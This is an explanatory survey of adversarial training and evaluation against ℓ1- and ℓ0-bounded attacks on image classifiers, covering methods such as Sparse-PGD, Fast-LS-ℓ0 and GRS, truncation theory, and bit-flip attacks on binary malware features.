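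The first two robust columns give accuracy under the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. The ℓ1-trained network is the best on every measure, including clean accuracy. Part of its lead comes from training against ℓ1 attacks alone, while the other three networks were also trained to resist ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Model size doesn't explain the lead, because both networks from Maini and colleagues have the same basic design as the ℓ1-trained one, and the network from Madaan and colleagues is larger. The last column shows that weaker attacks had overstated ℓ1 robustness by three to seven points.

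The ℓ1-trained network's score may also be slightly too high, because AutoAttack relies heavily on ℓ1-APGD, the attack the network was trained against. Five other attacks together lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, and Croce and Hein suspect that the network slightly overfit to the training attack.

### Why ℓ1 training collapses

Catastrophic overfitting is mainly a problem of one-step training under ℓ∞, but under ℓ1 it also happens with multi-step attacks. Croce and Hein trained a network with ten steps of SLIDE, changing a fixed 1% of the values at each step. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD. After about 4,000 updates its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to zero, though it still resisted SLIDE well. Changing 5% of the values per step prevented the collapse, but SLIDE is a weaker attack at that setting, and the final robust accuracy was only about 50%. Croce and Hein hypothesize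 that SLIDE's training examples all have much the same sparsity, so the network is never trained on the other perturbations the threat model allows.

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis. Steps that change only the top few values produce sparse perturbations, and the network overfits to those and stays vulnerable to denser ones. One-step training is especially prone to this overfitting because a single SLIDE step from the clean image changes a fixed number of values by an equal amount. Every training perturbation therefore has the same form, and the network can learn to resist only that form, much as a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks can learn to resist only perturbations at the corners of the ℓ∞ box.

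Their method, Fast-EG-ℓ1, still takes one step but moves every value in proportion to its gradient, which is the steepest step under ℓ2:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\delta + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\epsilon}, \quad \epsilon_{\text{train}} = 2\epsilon.$$

Here Π is the projection onto the ℓ1 ball. At ε = 12, the step has a straight-line length of about 3.5. Spread over 3,072 values, a step of that length can produce a total change of up to about 190, far above the training budget of 24, so the projection often has to remove much of it. The number of values still changed after projection depends on how the gradient is distributed in that image, so sparsity varies between examples, and no setting controls it.

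| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 | Hours on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (multi-step) | 55.8% | 42.2% | – | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 | 50.3% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 36.5% | 45.8% | 1.01 |
| ATTA, which reuses earlier attacks | 46.6% | 33.7% | – | 0.67 |
| One step, stronger noise | 44.2% | 35.8% | 30.3% | 0.65 |
| One step, random start | 36.3% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 0.76 |

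The percentages are robust accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each have 100 classes. Fast-EG-ℓ1 is the most robust of the fast methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it is 5.5 points less robust than multi-step training but takes about a quarter of the time. The random start that fixed one-step ℓ∞ training helps much less against ℓ1 attacks, and training with it scores 14 points lower than Fast-EG-ℓ1 on CIFAR-10.

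The larger training budget matters as much as the change of step. When Jiang and colleagues trained at ε, the network reached only 69.7% clean and 38.2% robust accuracy. Training at 1.5ε raised these to 78.4% and 48.9%. At 2ε, robust accuracy peaked at 50.3% while clean accuracy fell to 76.1%, and at 3ε both were lower. The best of these clean scores is almost nine points below the 87.1% that Croce and Hein reached with ten-step training. The training set-ups differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much clean accuracy the shortcut loses.

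### How sparse are ℓ1 attacks?

An ℓ1 budget doesn't force attacks to be sparse, and Zhong and Liu cite work by Jiang and colleagues as evidence. Two 2026 studies measured how much ℓ1 attacks depend on sparsity.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one input value. They lowered the cap in stages from 1, which is no restriction, to 2/255. They attacked six ordinarily trained networks with ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they looked for the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

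Every combination had such a cap at 32/255 or lower. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, for example, ℓ1-APGD fooled the network on 96.0% of the images it had classified correctly, and still did so on 92.7% when no value could change by more than 16/255. A total change of 4 under that cap requires changing at least 64 values. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate from 89.0% to 85.0%.

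The capped attacks spread their changes over more values. Across the 18 combinations, the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The effective number of changed values, which gives little weight to tiny changes, nearly tripled.

For each successful capped attack, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped version on the same image with exactly the same total change. This ruled out the possibility that capped attacks look more spread out only because they use less of their budget. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the uncapped ℓ1-APGD attacks effectively altered 37 values, with a median largest change of 0.31, while the capped ones effectively altered 90, with a median largest change of 0.06. Both kinds nearly always worked, so many images have both a concentrated and a diffuse adversarial example of the same ℓ1 size.

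The cap has to apply during the attack's search. When Shirian and colleagues ran ℓ1-APGD without a cap and then trimmed the result to 16/255, it succeeded on only 46.7% of images, about 45 points less than when the cap applied throughout. For FMN the difference was 88 points. As in the three-pixel example, the attack is weaker because trimming discards part of the change, which a capped search could have moved elsewhere.

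Comparing success rates with and without a cap can make the capped attack look stronger than it is if the uncapped search was poor. Against an ImageNet vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some adversarial examples. The study reports the 67.3% success at a cap of 4/255 as 106% of the uncapped rate, but it is only 85% of the best rate found. Still, the overall pattern doesn't depend on weak searches. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, running ℓ1-APGD five times instead of once raised success with and without the cap by similar amounts.

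Adversarially trained networks gave more mixed results. Against Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network, ℓ1-APGD kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255, much as it did against ordinary networks. Against a network trained on three norms, it needed a looser cap of 64/255 to keep at least 95%. Against two transformers trained for ℓ∞ robustness, it fell below 95% at every cap tried, even 64/255. One would expect this if ℓ∞ training had removed most of the small, diffuse adversarial examples and left the concentrated ones.

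These comparisons rest on far fewer successful attacks. The budget of 4 is a third of the one used to train the ℓ1-trained network, which ℓ1-APGD fooled on only 8.7% of images. On the ImageNet transformer, SLIDE appeared to tolerate a cap of 4/255. But even without a cap it succeeded on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for ℓ1-APGD, so its tolerance is weak evidence about the adversarial examples it failed to find.

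In the second study, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the norm itself. The ℓp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 gives the ℓ1 norm, p = 2 gives the ℓ2 norm, and values in between give intermediate norms. They attacked nine network designs on four image datasets with p between 1 and 2. For each norm, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean level, which made the attacks about equally effective. They measured sparsity with two indices of how unevenly the change is distributed, including the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality.

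Attacks generally became less sparse as p rose, but sparsity peaked near p = 1.3. Against adversarially trained networks, the attacks at that peak were the sparsest, even compared with those at p = 1. This is partly because Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and a different algorithm, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, from p = 1.01 upwards. Although the norms at p = 1 and p = 1.01 are almost identical, ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its pixel counts support this reading.) The sparsity of an ℓ1 attack therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the norm.

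Adversarial training also made the attacks denser. After Duhme and colleagues trained networks on attacks with p drawn at random between 1 and 2, attacks with p near 1 changed a larger share of the image, and for some transformers almost all of it. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects especially well against sparse attacks. But the denser attacks could also result from larger budgets, because the budget was raised for each network until the attack worked, so more robust networks faced larger ones. Since no value can change by more than 1, a larger ℓ1 budget tends to spread over more pixels regardless of what the network has learned.

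## How can a model be trained against changes to a few pixels?

An attacker with an ℓ1 budget can change many values only if the changes are small on average. With an ℓ0 budget of k pixels, the attacker can change at most k pixels but can give each one any colour. The inner search of adversarial training therefore has to find both the right pixels and the right colours, and it has to be fast enough to repeat for every batch.

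### Why choosing pixels is hard

Once an attacker has chosen k pixels, the allowed changes to them form a box, as in the ℓ∞ case, which PGD can search easily. The ℓ0 threat model is the union of the boxes for every possible set of k pixels, so it isn't convex. A CIFAR-10 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ of these boxes when k = 20, and an image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 10⁵⁶⁵ when k = 200. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest ℓ0 change that fools a model is NP-hard, so practical attacks have to approximate it.

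An ℓ0 attack can choose which pixels to change using the same linear estimate that gives the steepest ℓ∞ and ℓ1 steps. For each pixel, it uses the gradient to predict the damage from moving every colour channel to whichever end of its range should hurt the model more. It then changes the k pixels with the largest predicted damage. These predictions can be inaccurate because the moves are large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures damage as the fall in the model's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It proves that the prediction for one pixel can be off by up to λC/2, where C is the number of channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. An ℓ∞ attack can reduce such errors by taking smaller steps, but replacing one changed pixel with another is a large move whatever the step size.

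Earlier attacks were too weak or too slow for training. PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result onto k pixels, so the attack tends to get stuck on a poor set of pixels. Sparse-RS tries random pixels and colours and keeps any changes that help. It is strong but usually needs thousands of tries per image.

### Sparse-PGD: separating where from how much

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, split the change into two parts:

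$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The magnitude tensor p holds a proposed change for every channel of every pixel. The mask m is 1 for up to k selected pixels and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies p and m entry by entry. Only the valid pixel range limits p, so the attack can update it with sign steps, as in ℓ∞ training. The mask's entries can't change gradually, so the attack gives each pixel a continuous score m̃ and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

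Each step of Sparse-PGD works as follows:

1. Apply the selected changes to the image and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ.
2. Move p by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it so that every pixel would stay between 0 and 1.
3. Move the scores m̃ a distance β in the direction of g ⊙ p ⊙ σ′(m̃), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
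4. Select the k pixels with the highest new scores.

Selecting the top k has no useful gradient because a slight change in the scores usually doesn't change the selection. Step 3 therefore leaves the selection out of its calculation.

Step 2 can use either of two gradients. The sparse gradient, g ⊙ m, is zero outside the mask, so it changes p only at the selected pixels. The unprojected gradient, g ⊙ σ(m̃), changes p at every pixel, including those not yet selected. The table shows one step on three invented grey pixels, with k = 1 and α = β = 0.25.

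| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Proposed change p | +0.50 | −0.30 | +0.60 |
| Score m̃ | 0.40 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| Selected | **yes** | no | no |
| Gradient g | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| New p, sparse gradient | +0.75 | −0.30 | +0.60 |
| New p, unprojected gradient | +0.75 | −0.55 | +0.85 |
| New score | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.85 |
| Selected next | no | **yes** | no |

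Pixel B overtakes pixel A because the loss is more sensitive to B. B enters the image with its old change of −0.30 if the attack uses the sparse gradient, and with a larger change of −0.55 if it uses the unprojected gradient. The sparse gradient is better at refining the current selection, and the unprojected one is better at exploring new pixels.

If the attack keeps failing and the selection stays the same for three steps, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of each part of the attack on an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 49.4% under PGD₀ without restarts. Splitting the change into p and m without continuous scores weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding the random redraws lowered it to 18.1%.

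Zhong and Liu later extended the method to patches and other shapes by having the mask select where to place a fixed pattern instead of selecting single pixels.

### Training with sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and colleagues used 20-step Sparse-PGD in two existing training methods. The first version, sAT, follows Mądry and colleagues in training only on the altered images. The second, sTRADES, uses the TRADES loss, which penalizes changes in the output. For each batch, the program picks one of the two gradients at random. It also waits ten steps instead of three before redrawing the scores, because a 20-step attack has few steps left to recover from a restart.

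Picking the gradient at random makes the model much more robust. With sTRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at k = 20 was 41.5% when training always used the sparse gradient and 39.4% when it always used the unprojected one. Alternating between them every five passes through the data raised it to 51.5%, and choosing at random for each batch raised it to 61.7%. This is probably because a network can overfit to a single attack's patterns, as it does when ℓ1 training always changes the same share of the values.

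The training budget matters as much. To resist 20 changed pixels, the best network trained on 120:

| Pixels changed in training | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at k = 20 | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

Fast-EG-ℓ1 also uses a larger budget in training than in testing, but only twice as large. The sixfold increase probably makes up for a weak search, because a 20-step attack that can change more pixels is more likely to include some that matter. It doesn't make the network robust to 120 changed pixels. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the sAT network, which was also trained with 120, accuracy had fallen to 19.5% at 30 pixels.

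### Sparse-AutoAttack and the main results

Like AutoAttack, Sparse-AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence: Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient, and Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Zhong and colleagues left out AutoAttack's adaptive step size and special loss because neither helped under ℓ0.

| Data and test budget | Training | Clean | Robust |
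|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| | PGD₀ | 77.5% | 2.4% |
| | PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| | sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| | sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| | PGD₀ | 76.0% | 1.8% |
| | sAT | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| Traffic signs, 600 pixels | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| | PGD₀ | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| | sAT | 99.8% | 85.4% |

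Training on PGD₀ gave almost no robustness, so the result depends heavily on the attack used in training. sTRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than sAT. On ImageNet-100, sAT scored three points higher than ordinary training on clean images, but the test used only 500 images, so the difference could be chance. The budgets in the table are hard to compare across datasets because 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, while 200 are 0.4% of an ImageNet-100 image and 600 are 1.2% of a traffic sign image.

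Sparse-RS, an attack that uses no gradients, did almost all of the damage to the CIFAR-10 networks. It brought sTRADES down to 61.8% accuracy, while Sparse-PGD alone left it at 81.7% or more. That gap is a sign of gradient masking. Zhong and colleagues attribute the masking to the non-convex budget, because the projection often pulls each update far from the gradient direction. They also note that Sparse-RS was still finding new adversarial examples when its 10,000 tries ran out, so the 61.7% depends on a random search that had not finished.

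### Why one-step training picks the wrong pixels

Twenty attack steps per batch take a lot of computation, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

This is catastrophic overfitting again, with different symptoms. A collapsed ℓ∞ network still classifies clean images well, but under one-step ℓ0 training, clean accuracy swung wildly from one pass through the data to the next, and the network was more accurate on the altered training images than on the clean ones. Starting from a random change to the image, which prevents the collapse in much one-step ℓ∞ training, didn't help.

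To find the cause, Zhong and colleagues took the changes found by the one-step attack and scaled them down. In a collapsed ℓ∞ network, weaker versions of the training attack can succeed where the full-strength version fails, but that didn't happen here. A network trained against changes to 20 pixels had 77.5% clean accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at or above 69.1% at every scale and rose to 90.4% at full strength, yet Sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on every image. The successful attacks were also far from the one-step changes in ℓ0 distance. The network had learned to resist changes at the pixels the one-step attack picked, but the damaging pixels were elsewhere. Remedies that adjust only the size of the changes therefore don't fix the problem.

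Training against changes to more pixels improves the choice of locations somewhat, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. At 120 pixels, the one-step sAT network had only 32.5% clean accuracy and still no robust accuracy.

### A rougher loss surface

Zhong and colleagues argue that ℓ0 training is also unstable because the loss it minimizes is unusually rough. Suppose the weights move slightly from θ₁ to θ₂, and the worst allowed change to an image moves from δ₁ to δ₂. If the network's outputs vary smoothly, the gradients of the worst-case loss satisfy

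$$\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; a\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + b\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4c,$$

where a, b and c are constants that depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights come together, but the second doesn't have to. A tiny update to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, so the training gradient can jump.

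The size of the possible jump depends on how far apart two allowed changes can be. Two changes of 120 pixels each can be up to 26.8 apart in straight-line distance, compared with 6.9 for an ℓ1 budget of 24, 3.5 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 1 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These distances only limit how rough the loss can be, so Zhong and colleagues measured its curvature around trained networks. The curvature was higher under ℓ0 than under the other norms, even when the ℓ0 attack could change only one pixel, and it grew with the budget.

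The link between roughness and collapse is less certain. Only the ℓ0 networks in the comparison collapsed, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ networks were trained with Fast-EG-ℓ1 and GradAlign, which are designed to prevent collapse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. A test within ℓ0 training is more informative. The original 20-step sAT stops altering an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Without this early stop, the gradients grew much larger and even 20-step training collapsed.

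### Soft labels and a trade-off loss

The remedy smooths the loss in two ways. A trade-off loss mixes the clean and worst-case losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,L(x) + w \max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta)$$

The jump in the second term of the inequality shrinks in proportion to w, because the clean loss doesn't depend on the attack. But if w is too small, the model gets little training against attacks. Soft labels replace a label such as "100% cat" with probabilities spread over the classes, which limits how quickly the loss itself can change with the model's weights.

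TRADES already does both, because it includes the clean loss and uses the network's prediction on the clean image as the target for the altered one. Zhong and colleagues added random noise on the training images and self-adaptive training, which builds soft labels from a running average of the network's past predictions. They call the combination Fast-LS-ℓ0. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at k = 20 for networks trained with a one-step attack.

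| | sAT | sAT with trade-off loss | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% |
| With noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
| With self-adaptive training | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% |
| With both | 43.8% | 39.2% | **63.0%** |

Most of the improvement comes from soft labels. Self-adaptive training, which uses them, raised sAT from zero to 29.3% on its own, whereas the trade-off loss alone barely helped. The attack used in training also matters. One-step sTRADES rose from 31.0% to 55.4% when the attack maximized the TRADES penalty instead of the ordinary loss, although this made almost no difference once both additions were in place.

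| CIFAR-10, k = 20 | Clean | Robust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sAT, 120 pixels | 32.5% | 0.0% | – |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0 (one step) | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |
| 20-step sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| 20-step sAT, self-adaptive | 80.4% | 55.5% | 5 h 24 min |
| 20-step sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| 20-step sTRADES, both additions | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 slightly exceeds the robust accuracy of the original sTRADES in less than a sixth of the time, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. The shorter attack doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the same additions lowered the clean accuracy of 20-step sTRADES by about as much. On ImageNet-100 at k = 200, Fast-LS-ℓ0 reached 82.4% clean and 72.4% robust accuracy in 44 hours, while 20-step sTRADES reached 84.8% and 75.8% in 359 hours.

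Smoothing also seems to have reduced the gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, the Fast-LS-ℓ0 model kept 67.2% accuracy under the better version of Sparse-PGD and 65.4% under Sparse-RS, a gap of about two points. The gap was about 20 points for the original sTRADES.

### Do the results hold up against newer attacks?

The attack of Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero, looks for the smallest number of changed values that fools the model. It replaces the count with a smooth stand-in that has a gradient:

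$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 to one value counts as 0.996, almost a full change, while a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. On its own, the stand-in leaves many tiny changes in place, so after each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the model and lowers it otherwise. On one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the median number of changed values from 3,070 to 32.

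With a fixed budget, σ-zero beat Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and PGD₀ in 17 of 18 comparisons, but none of the models in those comparisons had been trained on ℓ0 attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests σ-zero on two models that had, sAT and sTRADES. At k = 20, sAT kept 78.4% accuracy and sTRADES 85.8% under σ-zero, compared with 35.2% and 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack on the same 2,000 images. The higher figures under σ-zero are poor evidence that the networks are robust. σ-zero minimizes the number of changed values rather than changed pixels, so its objective doesn't favor altering all three channels of a pixel it has already changed. It also relies on gradients, which are misleading on these networks.

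The paper measured how misleading gradients are by comparing, partway through a search, the damage the gradient predicted for adding each pixel with the damage the pixel actually did. The correlation between the two rankings was positive on nine networks trained for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 robustness, but it was −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES. On those two, the pixels the gradient ranked highest tended to do less damage than average. The gradient's choice of colour was no better than chance.

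Its own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient only for suggestions. It starts from k random pixels with random colours and repeats these steps:

1. Score every unused pixel by the damage the gradient predicts, and every pixel in use by the damage it seems to be doing.
2. Draw some pixels to add and an equal number to drop, favouring good additions and weak current pixels but leaving room for chance.
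3. Set each added pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient's sign indicates.
4. Run the network, and keep the swap only if the loss really moved in the attacker's favour.

GRS also avoids suggesting the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap. Step 4 has by far the largest effect. When GRS accepted every swap, as Sparse-PGD does, sTRADES kept 87.2% accuracy instead of 58.0%. To see why, suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack on 20 pixels needs ten of them. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every move succeeds about once in 70 million tries, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

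| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, k = 20 | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| GRS, under half the compute | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Earlier version of GRS, about equal compute | 32.1% | 55.3% |

Both networks are therefore robust, but their robustness was overstated by about three points for sAT and six for sTRADES. AutoAttack revealed much larger drops in some ℓ∞ defences. Accuracy kept falling as the search grew longer, so an even longer search would probably bring sTRADES below 55.3%. It remains unexplained why GRS beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES, since no single use of the gradient seems to help there. The tests did not include Fast-LS-ℓ0.

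Certified defences avoid this dependence on the best available attack. One common kind makes many copies of the image, blanks out random parts of each, and takes a majority vote over the predictions. A few changed pixels are missing from most of the copies, so they can't overturn a clear majority. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead checks a network with branch-and-bound, a search that divides the possible pixel sets into groups and rules out whole groups at a time.

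### Truncation and the theory of ℓ0 training

Statistical theory suggests changing the classifier as well as the training. A linear classifier adds up evidence from every input value, so an attacker who can change one value without limit can outweigh all the others. Truncation removes the k largest and k smallest contributions before adding. Suppose five values contribute +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, where a positive total means class 1. If the attacker turns the +0.4 into −50, the ordinary total falls from +0.9 to −49.5. Truncation with k = 1 removes the −50 and the +0.3, leaving a total of +0.2, so the classifier still correctly predicts class 1.

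Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, worked out how much this can achieve in an idealized case. Each of d input values equals the same faint signal, positive for one class and negative for the other, plus independent noise. The signal is c/√d, which keeps the task equally hard as d grows. They proved that the outcome changes sharply when the attacker can alter about √d values:

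- If k grows more slowly than √d (strictly, if it stays below d raised to some power less than ½), a truncated classifier does as well under attack as the best possible classifier does without one.
- If k grows faster than √d in the same sense, no classifier beats a coin toss.

The threshold makes sense because each value provides evidence of order 1/√d. After truncation, k altered values can shift the total by only about k/√d, which is negligible when k is far below √d. Above the threshold, the attacker can alter enough values to make the two classes look almost the same. Below it, robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy in this model. This result doesn't carry over directly to photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related and some regions matter far more than others.

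The 2022 result assumes that the designer knows how the data are generated. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, studied a truncated linear classifier that has to learn its weights from n training examples. For this classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attacker lowers a positive total most by pushing the k largest terms far below the rest, so the worst truncated total is the sum of the d − 2k smallest original terms. In the example above, that is −0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = +0.2, so no change to a single value can flip the answer.

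They proved that, for any data distribution and with probability at least 1 − η, the learned weights ŵ satisfy

$$\text{err}(\hat{w}) \le \text{err}(w^*) + c\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\log\frac{en\left[\binom{d}{2k}+\binom{d}{2}\right]}{d}} + 5\sqrt{\frac{2\log(8/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Here err is the error under attack, w* is the best weights for a truncated classifier, and c is a fixed constant. The two binomial coefficients come from the proof, which rewrites truncation as a set of ordinary linear tests. One group orders the terms by comparing every pair, and the other covers every set of terms that could survive truncation. As n grows, both square roots shrink to zero, so adversarial training approaches the best truncated classifier.

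The guarantee assumes a perfect attack during training and needs a lot of data. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, 60 of them altered, and 50,000 training images, the middle term is about 5.6 even if c is only 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at that scale. The idea may still be useful in practice. Delgosha and colleagues describe earlier work with Mark Beliaev that replaced the sums in a neural network's first layer with truncated ones. In experiments, these networks resisted ℓ0 attacks when trained adversarially.

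## What changes when the inputs are binary and the attack flips bits?

When every input value is 0 or 1, an ℓ0 attacker only has to choose which values to change, because each can change in just one way. Binary inputs are common in malware detection, where each value records whether a program has some feature, such as permission to send text messages. They also occur in text recognition, where software often converts a scan to pure black and white before reading it.

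### What the norms measure on 0/1 inputs

Each entry of δ is now 1 (a bit switched on), −1 (a bit switched off) or 0. If an attack flips k bits, and k is at least 1, then

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \|\delta\|_1 = k, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{k}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1.$$

Changing 10110 to 11100 flips the second and fourth bits, so the ℓ0 and ℓ1 distances are both 2. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, and it would still be 1 if all five bits had flipped, which is why Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, recommend ℓ0 for binary data. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, limit a malware attacker to an ℓ1 budget of k, which on binary inputs is the same as an ℓ0 budget of k because both count the flipped bits.

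On binary inputs, an ℓ∞ budget below 1 allows no bit flips, and a budget of 1 allows any number of them. Letting the attack use fractional values and then rounding the result at 0.5 only moves this threshold from 1 to 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used for handwritten digits, a 0 can rise to at most 0.3 and a 1 can fall to at least 0.7, so both round back to their original values. With a budget of 0.6, every bit can cross 0.5, so the attacker can flip any number of them.

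Rounding the inputs is a possible defence. In *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) converted malware features to 0 or 1 by comparing each with a threshold, so that only the number of changed features matters, not how far each one moves. But a tiny change can still flip a feature that is just below its threshold.

The ℓ1 and ℓ0 distances also stop matching if the attack uses fractional values. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, an attack can raise 20 features from 0 to 0.5, which produces 20 flips if 0.5 rounds up. If it spreads the same budget over 100 features, each rises by only 0.1, and rounding removes every change. An evaluation therefore has to count flips after rounding.

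### Turning a gradient into flips

Flipping bit i changes it from xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ, so the linear estimate of the rise in loss is (1 − 2xᵢ)gᵢ, where g is again the gradient. An attacker with k flips can choose the k bits with the largest estimates. As with pixel-sparse attacks, these estimates can be far off because each change covers the full range of the value.

Many attacks avoid such large moves by searching over fractional values and rounding at the end. There are three common ways to round:

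- **Deterministic rounding** turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and the rest into 0.
- **Randomised rounding** turns a value of 0.7 into 1 with a probability of 70%.
- **Prioritised rounding** starts from the original input and flips bits one at a time, beginning with those the attack moved furthest. It runs the detector after each flip and stops as soon as the input passes as benign.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) introduced prioritised rounding. The table shows an invented app with four absent features. In this example, the detector classifies the app as benign only if features A and B are both present.

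| | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Detected |
| After the fractional search | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | |
| Deterministic rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Detected |
| Randomised rounding: chance of a 1 | 45% | 40% | 30% | 5% | Evades 18% of the time |
| Prioritised rounding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Evades with two flips |

The search had found the right features, but deterministic rounding discarded that information. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi saw the same effect with the CW attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change and tends to leave many small fractional changes. Against an ordinary malware detector, CW succeeded on every malicious app with prioritised rounding and on 49.45% with the next-best rounding method. For σ-zero, which already concentrates its changes on a few features, the success rates were 100% and 94.88%. Part of this advantage comes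 from running the detector after every flip, which makes prioritised rounding itself a short search.

### Greedy flips and black-and-white images

An attack can also skip the fractional values and flip bits directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this without gradients. The basic attack tries flipping each pixel in turn, keeps the flip that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label, and repeats. A refined version, SCAR, flips only pixels on the border between black and white areas, where changes are harder to see. It also uses fewer queries by first trying pixels close to the last flip or that looked promising in the previous round.

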